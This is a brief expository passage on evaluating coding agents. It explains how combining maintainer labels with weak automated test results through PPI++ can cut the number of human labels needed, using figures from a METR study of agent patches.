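Weak tests can still reduce the number of human labels needed, because PPI++ works with any cheap grader. In METR's study, the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 23%. If maintainers reject nearly every patch that fails the tests, the correlation between test results and maintainers' verdicts is about 0.47. Combining 100 maintainer labels with test results on many more tasks would then score one agent about as precisely as 128 maintainer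 labels alone. That is a larger saving than Li's judges of code patches typically achieved.
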